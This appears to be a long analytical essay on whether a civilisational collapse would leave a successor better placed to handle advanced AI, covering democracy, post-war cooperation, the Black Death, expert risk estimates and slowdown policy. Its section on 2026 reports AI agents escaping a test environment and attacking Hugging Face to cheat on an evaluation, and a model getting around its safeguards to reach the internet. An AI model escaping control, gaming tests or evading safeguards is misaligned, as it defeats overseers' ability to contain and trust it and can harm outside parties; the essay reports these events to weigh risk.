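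Some of Hanson's readers rejected the link between population and innovation. One argued that historically innovation allowed population to grow, not the other way round, and that a population a tenth of today's size could innovate more with much better institutions. This is possible, but Hanson notes that firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation, with little success.

Other readers doubted that insular groups would inherit the world unchanged. Three hundred million Amish couldn't all live in small farming communities in the United States, and those who moved to cities would meet the culture that has lowered everyone else's fertility. If nobody else was willing to innovate, a group that was could also become very rich, so some members would be tempted to try. Another reader thought a gradual decline was unlikely. Industrial supply chains need many engineers to constantly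 repair and redesign them, so a society would either stay competent or collapse quickly.

MacAskill describes a scenario in which population falls and advanced AI is banned after some frightening accidents. By 2400, a few hundred million people might be left, too few and too poorly equipped to make advanced chips. In his example, the ban follows a first, successful transition to advanced AI, but a ban before that transition could have the same result.

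A slow decline could delay AI for a long time with no mass death and much less loss of knowledge than a sudden collapse. As long as somebody still made storage drives, people could keep copying their files to new ones, and alignment research could continue for generations while AI development stood still. But Hanson expects the groups that take over to discard many present-day values and innovations, and a community that had avoided computers for two hundred years might not have kept the files.

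## Whether disasters leave better or worse institutions

A successor that inherited few alignment methods would depend more on its laws, its governments and its people's ability to cooperate. Past disasters offer some evidence of how these might turn out, but most of it comes from the lifetimes of the survivors and their grandchildren, and a successor might emerge centuries after the collapse.

### Where the surviving democracies would be

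In his Forethought essay, MacAskill suggests that a catastrophe might leave the world less democratic by destroying the democracies that exist now. Beckstead similarly worried in his GiveWell post that a disaster that hit open societies hardest would leave authoritarian ones relatively stronger.

OscarD thinks this gets the geography of a nuclear war backwards. The United States and Europe would be major targets, but Russia, China, the Middle East and much of Africa would suffer about as badly. The places with the best prospects are far from the likely targets, export food in normal years, and have long coastlines, since the sea provides fish and keeps the land warmer. Australia, New Zealand and southern South America fit this description, and South Africa possibly does. OscarD got the list partly by asking AI models, but also cites a study that identified the five island nations most resilient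 to a sudden loss of sunlight. These were Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu, all of which are democracies.

This is a good answer to MacAskill's first reason, at least for nuclear war. But Australia and New Zealand together have a little over 30 million people, so if several hundred million people survived worldwide, most would live somewhere else.

A country can also survive without its democracy. Argentina was under military rule until 1983 and Chile until 1990, and most South Africans could not vote in a national election until 1994. A government facing food shortages and boatloads of refugees might suspend elections and never restore them. But Britain postponed general elections during both world wars and resumed them once the fighting in Europe was over.

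There is some evidence that democracy helps a society through a crisis. *Democratic Resilience*, part of a continuing review of research on collapse, reports that societies in which more people took part in government tended to recover better from catastrophes such as large volcanic eruptions. It also finds that democracies have generally managed crises better than other states in recent decades. However, many of today's democracies are rich, and wealth helps in a crisis under any government.

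### Which community rebuilds

The war might leave many isolated communities, only some of which become democracies. OscarD argues that the number of democracies matters less than whether the communities that rebuild industry and spread across the world are democratic. If inclusive institutions help economies grow, as Acemoglu and Robinson believe, democracies would have an advantage.

To see how often democracy arises independently, OscarD had the AI model Claude list 74 major civilisations and score each on how democratic it was and how much it owed to earlier democracies. This gave about four independent origins: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois confederacy in North America, and Tlaxcala, a state in central Mexico that held out against the Aztecs. OscarD checked the borderline cases quickly by hand and calls the result weak evidence.

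OscarD concludes that if more than a few dozen separate communities survived, at least one would probably develop some democratic elements. The arithmetic supports this. If each of n communities has an independent chance of 4 in 74, the chance of at least one democracy is

1 − (70/74)ⁿ,

which is about 74 per cent for 24 communities and 86 per cent for 36.

But one democracy among 36 communities won't help much if a non-democratic community builds the first chip plant. Suppose each democracy is k times as likely as each non-democracy to rebuild industry first. With democracies making up 4 in every 74 communities, the chance that a democracy is first is 4k/(4k + 70). A tenfold advantage gives about 36 per cent, and an even chance requires an advantage of 17.5 times. Good institutions probably help growth, but nobody has shown that they help that much.

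The figure of 4 in 74 is probably too low for this purpose. Many civilisations on the list could have learned about democracy from an earlier one, so they had no chance to invent it independently. OscarD also notes that democracy might have arisen around the time of industrialisation whatever had come before, and most civilisations had no industry. On the other hand, "some democratic elements" is a low standard. Only a minority of the people living in Athens could vote.

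Survivors would also remember democracy. OscarD expects fairly strong memories of its value to last for tens or hundreds of years in places like Australia and New Zealand, though perhaps not for thousands. Books can preserve such memories longer. The founders of the United States borrowed from the Roman Republic, which had ended about 1,800 years earlier. But Napoleon, who knew the same history, made himself first a consul and then an emperor.

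OscarD also suggests, without much confidence, that people in a history without democracies would be unlikely to ask how common democracies are across possible histories. Nearly everyone who asks would therefore live in a history that has them, however rare such histories are. If this is right, the existence of democracy today tells us little about how often it would arise again.

OscarD and MacAskill disagree less than they appear to. OscarD probably agrees with MacAskill that today's world is unusually democratic and that a successor would be less democratic on average, but still expects a successor to be a democracy. Someone who put the chance of a democratic successor at 70 per cent could accept both views.

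### War and cooperation

A successor civilisation could hold elections and still have crueller values than people today. In one online exchange, people imagined 100 worlds that collapsed and then recovered their technology. One respondent expected worse values than today's in 50 of them and better values in 30. Another expected worse values in 69 and better values in one, while a third leaned slightly towards better. They had very little evidence for these estimates, but researchers have studied how people change after smaller disasters.

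*Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed the data from 16 studies of people who had lived through wars or whose families had. The studies suggest that MacAskill is wrong to expect people to be less cooperative and trusting after a catastrophe, at least towards their neighbours, but they give little reason to hope that people would treat outsiders better.

Some of the best evidence comes from Sierra Leone, where a civil war from 1991 to 2002 killed more than 50,000 civilians and drove nearly half the population from their homes. Researchers surveyed over 10,000 households three to five years after the war ended, and 44 per cent of respondents said someone in their household had been killed in it. People from households that had directly suffered violence were 6.5 percentage points more likely than others to attend community meetings and 2.6 points more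 likely to vote.

People might exaggerate their good deeds in a survey, so other researchers had them play games for real rewards. In a typical game, a player divides some money with an anonymous partner who has no say. Eight years after the war, victims in north-western Sierra Leone were less selfish than non-victims by 23 percentage points when the partner came from their own village. The researchers found no comparable difference when the partner came from a distant village. In another study, young street footballers exposed to more violence gave more to their team-mates but not to their opponents, and they got more yellow and red cards.

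Bauer and colleagues' combined estimates show a similar pattern. The estimates are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people normally differ from each other.

| What the studies measured | Average effect of exposure to war | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of cooperation together | 0.07 to 0.08 | 17 |
| Behaviour in games towards one's own group | 0.24 to 0.25 | 12 |
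| Behaviour in games towards outsiders | 0.04 (could easily be chance) | 4 |
| Trust, as people reported it | −0.04 to 0 (could easily be chance) | 9 |

An effect of 0.25 would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 60th percentile, while an effect of 0.08 would move them only to about the 53rd.

Preventing an AI race would require cooperation with outsiders, because rival states would have to believe each other's promises to slow down. Greater kindness between neighbours within each state would not help much. Bauer and colleagues found no sign that war makes people treat outsiders worse, but they had only four estimates. They warn that greater loyalty within groups could harden divisions between groups, which might help explain why so many countries return to war.

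Who counts as an outsider depends on the war. Bauer and colleagues suggest that an attack from abroad might unite a whole nation, while a civil war might unite each ethnic group but push the groups apart. In Tajikistan, where the civil war of the 1990s often set neighbours against each other, people exposed to violence trusted a random person from their own village less than others did, even 13 years later. This difference was largest where the opposing groups lived side by side. But the same people joined more local groups, perhaps because they could choose whom they met there.

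OscarD gives a different reason to expect cooperation to survive. Ruthless people might do best in the first months by looting, but over the following years the most cooperative communities might survive better than lone looters. This is plausible, although a community also has to cooperate well to raid its neighbours.

An important limitation of the war studies is that they compare people who suffered more with people in the same society who suffered less. If the war had made everyone in Sierra Leone less cooperative, but had affected victims less than others, these studies would still have found a positive effect. Attackers may also have targeted leading families, who were already more active in their communities. The researchers tried to allow for this by comparing people within the same village and adjusting for their wealth before the war, but couldn't rule it out.

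The effects did not fade over the dozen or so years that most of the studies cover. A 2010 survey of nearly 40,000 people in 35 countries also included questions about what respondents' parents and grandparents had suffered, as far back as the Second World War. People whose families had suffered more were more active in community groups and political parties but trusted central government less. This suggests that the effects can last for two generations, but OscarD's laboratory of 2300 is about ten generations away.

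### Stricter rules

Bauer and colleagues discuss a theory that groups at war do better if their members follow the group's rules, so danger may make people enforce whatever rules they already have. People whose rules tell them to share food would then share more of it, but people would also more strongly enforce rules that condemn homosexuality or require everyone to worship. The psychologist Michele Gelfand has found that, across 33 countries, those with a history of invasion, food shortages and disease tend to have stricter norms and less tolerance for people who break them. This is only a correlation between countries, but it fits the theory.

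A strict society might be better at enforcing a ban on dangerous AI experiments but worse at listening to an engineer who thought the official safety plan was wrong. Strictness also gives some support to MacAskill's fear that people after a catastrophe would be less morally open-minded, since a society that punishes unusual opinions is less likely to discover its own moral mistakes.

### Disease and mistrust

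Epidemics may harm trust more than wars do. *Epidemics and trust* (Aassve, Alfani and colleagues, 2021) studied the 1918 influenza using the General Social Survey, which regularly asks Americans whether most people can be trusted. It found evidence that survivors who migrated to the United States passed on lower trust to their descendants. The same researchers' VoxEU article, *Pandemics and social capital*, suggests that the cause may have been the social disruption and general mistrust people experienced during the pandemic.

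Wars and epidemics may affect trust differently because the danger comes from different people. In most of the wars that Bauer and colleagues studied, the attackers came from outside the community, so neighbours could protect each other, whereas in an epidemic any neighbour may carry a deadly infection. Tajikistan fits this explanation because the danger there also came from inside the village. If this is right, survivors of a war between distant powers might be loyal to each other and suspicious of strangers, while survivors of a pandemic might be suspicious of everyone. Neither outcome would make rival AI laboratories trust each other.

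The influenza study can't settle this. The pandemic began during the First World War, so their effects are hard to separate, and people who emigrate may differ from those who stay. Government responses might also matter. In Bocconi University's *The Social Effects of the Spanish Flu*, Alfani says a strong and successful response to Covid-19 could have led to greater unity, though he calls this "highly hypothetical". After a worldwide collapse, survivors would have seen their governments' response fail.

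Trust between states depends on their systems of government as well as on how individuals feel about foreigners. *Democratic resilience* describes a 2017 review in which Dan Reiter concluded that established democracies rarely fight each other, even after allowing for factors such as economic conditions and national interests. Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked people in Britain and the United States whether they would support attacking a country that was developing nuclear weapons, and found less support if the country was a democracy. If a successor civilisation's two leading powers were democracies, each would therefore have less reason to fear an attack by the other. But their companies might still race to develop AI, since most of today's leading AI companies are in the same democracy and compete fiercely.

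### How long caution lasts

Past disasters also provide a test of Beckstead's claim that people learn narrow lessons from warning shots. The 1918 influenza led people to prepare mostly for more influenza. The World Health Organization set up a network to monitor influenza viruses in 1952. In 1976, a virus that seemed to resemble the 1918 one killed a soldier at an American army base, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people by the end of the year. The epidemic never came, and the government stopped the programme after some of those vaccinated developed a rare form of paralysis.

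When Covid-19 arrived, Britain had a detailed plan for an influenza pandemic, and the official inquiry later found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. South Korea did much better at first because an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, had frightened the country only five years earlier, and it had since changed its rules so that new tests could reach hospitals quickly. This suggests that the lessons people learn from disasters can be even narrower than Beckstead thought, and that recent lessons work best.

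MacAskill thinks the world is not much better prepared for another pandemic than it was before Covid-19. He thinks the situation is worse in some ways, because pandemics have become more politicised and confidence in vaccines seems to have fallen. But Covid-19 killed far less than one per cent of the world's people. A disaster that killed most people would be much harder to forget, so the pandemic is weak evidence about how a collapse would affect the survivors.

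Many survivors of the First World War drew a broader lesson, that countries needed a permanent body to settle their disputes, and in 1920 they set up the League of Nations. The United States never joined. The League failed to stop Japan from seizing Manchuria or Italy from conquering Ethiopia, and a worse war began in 1939. People still remembered the first war, and fear of repeating it was one reason Britain and France gave way to Hitler over Czechoslovakia in 1938. Their leaders remembered how a crisis in the Balkans had grown into a world war and tried to prevent another, but they might have done better to resist Hitler earlier.

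A narrower lesson lasted longer. In 1925, countries agreed to ban the use of poison gas in war, and the armies that fought in Europe in the Second World War hardly used it against each other on the battlefield. But Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, and fear of retaliation probably did more than the treaty to restrain the European armies.

The years after the Second World War are the closest historical match for a successor's position. Fifty countries signed the United Nations Charter in June 1945, less than six weeks before the United States destroyed Hiroshima with a weapon most of the signatories didn't know about. In 1946, the United States, still the only country with atomic bombs, proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the terms, partly because it suspected they would preserve the American lead, and tested its own bomb in 1949.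 By the mid-1980s, the world had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads.

These governments had just been through the deadliest war in history and knew how dangerous the new weapon was, but they raced to build it because neither side trusted the other's terms. In OscarD's scenario, the successor civilisation might remember that an AI race had led to a nuclear war and still fail to agree on how to avoid another race. OscarD agrees with MacAskill that the benefit of a warning shot is probably small, and adds that the disaster could make international relations more suspicious and combative.

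The Cold War also shows that a lesson can carry over from one danger to another. Shortly before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, about how Europe's leaders went to war in 1914, and he was determined not to repeat their mistakes. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Caution may have contributed to that, along with deterrence and a good deal of luck.

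Institutions can also take on problems they were not founded to solve. Beckstead gave climate change as an example of a problem that past wars had not prepared countries for. But countries later used the United Nations, which they had founded because of a war, to negotiate treaties on the ozone layer and the climate. The ozone treaty worked very well, but the climate treaty has so far achieved much less than its supporters hoped.

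Beckstead seems mostly right about what people learn, but an institution with a broad enough purpose can make a narrow lesson more useful. The United Nations has outlived most of the people who remember the Second World War, which led to its creation. But it is only about 80 years old, and even a quick recovery from a global loss of industry would probably take about twice that long.

### Why the Black Death freed some peasants and bound others

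The Black Death is the best example of a disaster with lasting political effects, which differed across Europe. Before the plague, many peasants were serfs, who owed labour or payments to a landlord and could not leave without his permission. By about 1500, serfdom had nearly disappeared in England and was much weaker across most of western Europe. But in Prussia, Poland, Bohemia, Hungary and Russia, landlords tightened their control over peasants between the fifteenth and seventeenth centuries.

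The usual explanation for what happened in the west starts with the shortage of workers. Broadstreet's *How the Black Death Changed European History* explains that the plague made labour much more expensive relative to land, so workers could bargain harder and move more easily. A landlord who treated his serfs badly might lose them to another who paid them.

But a shortage of workers also gives landlords a stronger reason to use force. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that scarce labour and plentiful land tend to lead to serfdom or slavery if the government is willing to enforce it. Suppose that a free worker can demand a wage of w, that it costs s to feed a serf, and that it costs c to stop him from running away. Then serfdom pays if

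w − s > c.

The same rise in wages can end serfdom in one place and entrench it in another, depending on how much c, the cost of enforcement, rises. In an example with invented numbers, measured in bushels of grain a year, w is 12, s is 10 and c is 1 before the plague. Serfdom saves the landlord 2 bushels and costs him 1 to enforce, so he keeps his serfs. After the plague, w rises to 20 and the saving rises to 10. If neighbouring landlords and towns are so short of workers that they shelter runaways, c might rise to 15, and serfdom no longer pays. If the landlords agree to return each other's runaways and there are few towns to escape to, c might rise only to 5, which leaves the landlord a net gain of 5 bushels from serfdom, compared with 1 before the plague.

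English landlords did try to use force. A law of 1351 capped wages at their level before the plague and limited workers' movement, but employers who needed workers kept breaking it. The government crushed a great revolt in 1381, but serfdom kept declining. In Poland, the nobles had much more control over the law, and in 1496 they restricted how many peasants could leave each village. They could also make large profits by selling grain to western Europe. But most of the tighter restrictions on peasants in eastern Europe came more than a century after the plague first struck, so the plague can be only part of the explanation.

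Gingerich and Vogler (2020), in *Pandemics and Political Development*, suggest that regions also differed because the shock was not the same everywhere. They argue that a pandemic undermines serfdom only if it kills enough people to raise the price of labour relative to other things, such as land. Death rates varied considerably from place to place, according to a University of Virginia account of their work.

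Gingerich and Vogler compared parts of German-speaking Europe that suffered more from the plague with parts that suffered less. The places hit hardest were more likely to develop inclusive political institutions and a more equal distribution of land. Nearly six centuries later, the Nazi Party also won a significantly lower share of the vote in those places in the elections of 1930 and July 1932.

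It is hard to be sure that the plague caused a difference in voting so long afterwards. The plague often spread along trade routes, so the places it hit hardest may already have been richer and freer. Researchers can adjust for the differences they know about, but few good records survive from the fourteenth century. Studies that find effects lasting for centuries also get more attention than those that find nothing, which can make such effects look more common than they are.

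The plague also left a much worse legacy. In many German towns, people blamed the Jews for it and murdered them. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that towns where this happened were more likely to see attacks on Jews in the 1920s and gave the Nazis more votes in 1928. A disaster can apparently give peasants more say in their villages and also lead their neighbours to blame a minority, with both effects lasting for centuries.

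The two explanations for the difference between east and west have different implications for a successor civilisation. If the number of deaths is decisive, as Gingerich and Vogler argue, a deadlier disaster might do more to free ordinary people. If the power of landlords is decisive, the outcome depends on who controls the land, weapons and law in the first years after the collapse, because wages can't rise much if workers have nowhere else to go.

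Both explanations also depend on workers being scarce. The Black Death killed people but left the fields and ploughs intact, and a modern pandemic might do the same. In an interview that IFLScience quotes, Gingerich said that Covid-19 had killed too few people to change the labour market this way, but that a pandemic that killed more people of working age could. In a nuclear winter, however, food would at first be scarcer than workers, so anyone who controlled a grain store could make people work on almost any terms.

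Even after a pandemic, workers would have this bargaining power only while employers needed them. High wages would also give employers a reason to replace workers with machines. People in a successor civilisation might win their freedom because their labour was scarce, then lose much of their bargaining power once AI could do the work.

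## How well the present civilisation is handling AI

The comparison depends on p1, the risk under present institutions, because a successor's institutions have to be judged against them. MacAskill uses illustrative figures of a 5 per cent risk now and a 20 per cent risk later. On those figures, a collapse would do enormous damage to humanity's prospects. Someone who puts p1 at 90 per cent would think humanity has much less to lose from a collapse.

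Researchers have tried to estimate p1 by asking experts. The behaviour of AI companies and governments in 2026 is another kind of evidence, and it is more recent than most of the experts' estimates.

### Estimates of the first-attempt risk

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group emailed nearly 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues. About 10 per cent replied, and the analysis covered 1,580 of them. They were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. In 2023, the median answer to the same question was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, according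 to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

The mean is well above the median because some people gave very high answers. About a quarter of respondents put the risk at 25 per cent or more. With x at 5 per cent, using the mean instead of the median as p1 raises the break-even value of p2 from about 5 per cent to about 14 per cent.

There are two reasons not to rely heavily on either figure. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample. The wording of a question can also change the answers a lot. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they gave 2098 as the date for the same chance that every occupation would be automated, although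 machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. If wording can shift a forecast by 56 years, it can probably shift an estimate of extinction risk too.

Individual estimates vary much more. In the table below, Hubinger's estimate comes from the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), and Irving's and Nanda's come from SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Ord's is the 2020 figure from *The Precipice*. The others come second-hand from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

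| Who | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | over 95% | AI "doom", loosely defined |
| Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | human extinction |
| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks | 10–20% | AI "doom", loosely defined |
| Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic | over 10% | human extinction within ten years |
| Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind | at least 10% | human extinction |
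| Toby Ord | about 10% | existential catastrophe from AI within a century |
| Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks | under 0.01% | AI "doom", loosely defined |

These people are answering different questions. The same collection lists the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at 46 per cent, which was his estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent. Hubinger's estimate covers only extinction within the next decade, whereas p1 also includes entrenched tyranny and has no deadline, so anyone who accepts his figure should set p1 higher.

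The figures also come from people with unusually strong views. People who think the danger is negligible have little reason to take a job preventing it or to attend an event about it. Irving and Nanda gave their figures in interviews filmed by Palisade Research, a non-profit that found its interviewees through personal contacts and admits that they aren't representative. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent before the event started.

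Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make the most pessimistic case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone, and they call for an international ban to stop anyone from building it. Because their claim is conditional, a reader could accept the whole argument and still put p1 at 50 per cent if they thought a ban had an even chance of holding until people found better methods.

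Most of the named estimates in that collection fall between 10 and 50 per cent. Nobody can check them against past cases, and each one includes a guess about how people will behave. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, like rolling dice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he thinks the right choices could make the risks very small. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. If alignment is too hard for anyone to solve, good choices would help only if they included not building superintelligence.

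### The record of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to SMARTmania, and about 700 took part in the attack. Outside investigators found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test worked so they could cheat on it.

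The attack did little damage, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own. In September, Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

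In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Anthropic then put off training its next large model until at least January 2027, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted better alignment and security first, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

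A delay of about six weeks is short compared with the centuries discussed in earlier sections, but it could be half of Anthropic's lead, if it has one. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to work on safety and security, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, though smaller-scale research continued and will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent on the day it announced the delay, so investors evidently didn't panic, though one day's trading proves little.

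Irving told Reuters that the AI companies exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination, and that they could stop on their own. OpenAI has no plan to do so. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", though it also proposes limits on how far superintelligence should surpass people.

Governments have done less than the companies. The White House got leading companies to sign an accord on superintelligence that encourages them to let outside evaluators in, but they can legally ignore it. Anthropic and OpenAI have separately promised evaluators the same sort of access employees have. Thezvi reports that the companies have let evaluators in but given them less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB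 53, a law on the most powerful models, and kept a separate one for its own use. A less scrupulous company could write an impressive framework for the regulator and not follow it.

The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. This is a small step, but they agreed to it before any comparable crisis. Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war.

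This record is mixed, but it shows one strength. The present civilisation has had a warning about AI itself, in which nobody died, and two leading companies slowed down within five months. Beckstead expected people to learn narrow lessons from disasters, and AI developers need a narrow lesson about AI agents. A successor that remembered a nuclear war would know why racing is dangerous, but it would have no experience of misbehaving agents until it built agents of its own.

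Most of the safeguards depend on companies choosing to keep them, which is a weakness. Agents that attack outsiders to cheat on a test are hard to reconcile with a p1 of 1 or 2 per cent, at least while nobody can reliably stop them. The responses suggest that this civilisation can react, at least to some extent. It is unclear whether it is doing unusually well, because there is no other civilisation to compare it with.

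### What a successor might lack, or do without

Some of the openness that helps today may be hard to reproduce. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of racing recklessly. Newspapers covered his warning, and other researchers, including Hubinger, supported him. In a police state, a scientist who did this would very likely be stopped or punished. OpenAI also let outside investigators examine the Hugging Face attack, so its rivals could learn from it. The leading companies now publish less of their research than they once did, but a successor civilisation run by generals might have no openness at all.

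Having only a few leading companies also has advantages, because they are few enough to negotiate with each other and they compete for the same staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". Thezvi likes the effect on recruitment but points out that Anthropic also speeds up the race to superintelligence by taking part in it. A successor civilisation with a single state laboratory would avoid a commercial race, but no other laboratory would be there to set a better example.

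Today's chip supply chain gives several countries some control over AI. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill writes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan should have considerable bargaining power as AI speeds up, because nobody can quickly replace their factories and machines. This makes it harder for one country to dominate. If a single region of a recovered world rebuilt the whole supply chain, no other country could restrain it by withholding parts.

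The present civilisation also has alignment research and people who know how to do it, and a collapse would destroy much of that work and expertise. Its main disadvantage is rivalry between major powers, which a successor would probably share unless one region recovered long before the rest.

### Buying time without a collapse

A collapse would do far more harm than the other ways to slow down AI that MacAskill discusses in his essay. A country that is ahead could use its lead to slow down at the most dangerous point. The United States might protect its models from theft, attract Chinese researchers and restrict exports of advanced chips, then slow its own development without falling behind.

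Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, but he hopes for an extra "year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability. If the United States slowed down alone for that long, it would lose its whole lead unless export controls slowed China as well. Thezvi is less worried because he doubts China would push much further once it caught up. The leader might also refuse to slow down when the time came, or use its lead to take over.

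The lead could rest on an agreement instead. MacAskill suggests that China might let the United States go first in return for a guaranteed share of power and benefits, if China could verify compliance by tracking computing power and researchers. He says that 80 per cent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 per cent chance of the whole pie. Both give the same amount of pie on average, so his claim depends on each extra slice being worth less than the last. That seems reasonable for wealth, but perhaps not for power, since a ruler may care a great deal about having no rivals.

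Rivals could also agree to slow down together. MacAskill is fairly hopeful about this because leaders already in power would not want an economy that doubled every six months and threatened their position. He also expects each side's spies to notice if the other speeds up, so the two countries would face the same choice repeatedly and could punish cheating.

A simple game shows when this works. Suppose each country gets 3 points a round if both go slowly and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 5. Cheating gains 2 points once, then loses 2 in every later round because the other country also starts racing. If δ is the chance that another round follows, keeping the agreement pays when

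3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least 0.5. When AI is still weak, a cheat can't win outright, so another round is likely and δ is high. Close to superintelligence, a country might expect a few months of secret progress to settle the contest for good. An agreement is therefore hardest to keep when slowing down matters most, unless the two sides have already built ways to check on each other.

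A joint project to build advanced AI would remove the race between its members. MacAskill says that one including China looks extremely infeasible at present, though he notes that Egypt and Israel became partners after several wars. But a single project could become so powerful that whoever controlled it would rule everyone else. A joint project would therefore lower the part of p1 that comes from reckless competition but raise the part that comes from tyranny.

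Regulation can slow every AI company in a country at once. Amodei wants Congress to require audits and embedded evaluators, and to limit how quickly companies can use new models to improve the next ones. UA.News reports that he proposes a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. A company that trained a new leading model every six months would spend about 8 per cent of its time waiting under a 14-day rule, and about half under a 90-day one.

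NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes another of his ideas, a series of checkpoints. When a model reached a certain level of capability, its makers would have to show that it was safe in specified ways before going further. OpenAI has a similar idea for superintelligence. Such limits need a measure of capability that everyone trusts, but the one OpenAI prefers, how well a model predicts text, is hard to compare between laboratories because they calculate it differently.

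A law would also solve a legal problem, because competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may break antitrust rules. OpenAI has asked legislators whether it could lawfully take part in a joint slowdown. Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that keep out smaller rivals. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this, since companies usually capture regulation slowly and in private, while AI rules are being argued over loudly in public. But national laws can't bind foreign companies, and MacAskill thinks software improvements would be very hard to police anywhere. He sees more promise in limits on chips and power stations, which inspectors can see.

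### An extra year or an extra century

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people in sophisticated ways, so alignment researchers would have had almost nothing to study. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. This fits Beckstead's view that most preparation gets easier as a technology comes closer.

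To see how much this matters, suppose that research loses half its value for every h years of normal progress that still separate people from advanced AI. If they spend n years at a level of technology d years short of it, their research is worth

n × 2^(−d/h)

years of research done on the brink. The first transistor came 75 years before ChatGPT, so d is at least 75 for survivors without transistors. If h is 5, a century of their research is worth about one day. Two years spent just one year short of advanced AI are worth about 1.7 years.

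With h at 15, though, the century is worth about 3.1 years and the two late years about 1.9. The numbers are invented, but the history of AI suggests that h is small for technical work. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure a machine's purpose was the one they really wanted. He saw the problem clearly, but he could not work on a solution with the computers of his day.

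A century's delay might help institutions more than research, if institutions recovered faster than industry. But the successor would still need an extra year or two just before building advanced AI, and the collapse would not provide it. The successor would have to choose to slow down, and people can make the same choice now without first losing billions of lives.

Amodei's argument also has weaknesses. A pause in 2023 would have held back the company he runs, and a developer could say every year that the next year would be a better time to slow down. Nobody knows exactly when the danger will become acute, so waiting for the most useful moment to slow down risks missing it.

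Some preparation also takes years, however good the models are. Amodei complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far more slowly than AI, which is a reason to start on laws and treaties early. The countries that founded Intelsat, a shared satellite network, began with temporary rules and took four years to replace them with permanent ones. If governments had begun negotiating over AI in 2023 and taken as long, they would finish in 2027.

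## What the argument implies for action

Suppose someone puts p1 at 80 per cent, p2 at 50 per cent and x at 5 per cent. By the break-even calculation, a collapse would lower the total risk from 80 to 52.5 per cent. People in this debate reject the conclusion that this person should therefore want a collapse, or at least shouldn't try very hard to prevent one. They give several reasons, some of which are weaker on their own than they look.

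### Why it would not justify a collapse

The plainest reason not to cause a collapse is that it would kill billions of people, who have a right not to be killed. A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, and causing a collapse would similarly kill people for the sake of others who don't exist yet. Anyone who treats this right as absolute would reject causing a collapse whatever the value of p2.

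But many people who believe in rights think violating them is permissible when enough is at stake, and humanity's whole future would exceed almost any threshold they might set. People who judge acts only by their outcomes may also give seven billion deaths almost no weight compared with that future. Both groups therefore need another reason not to cause a collapse deliberately.

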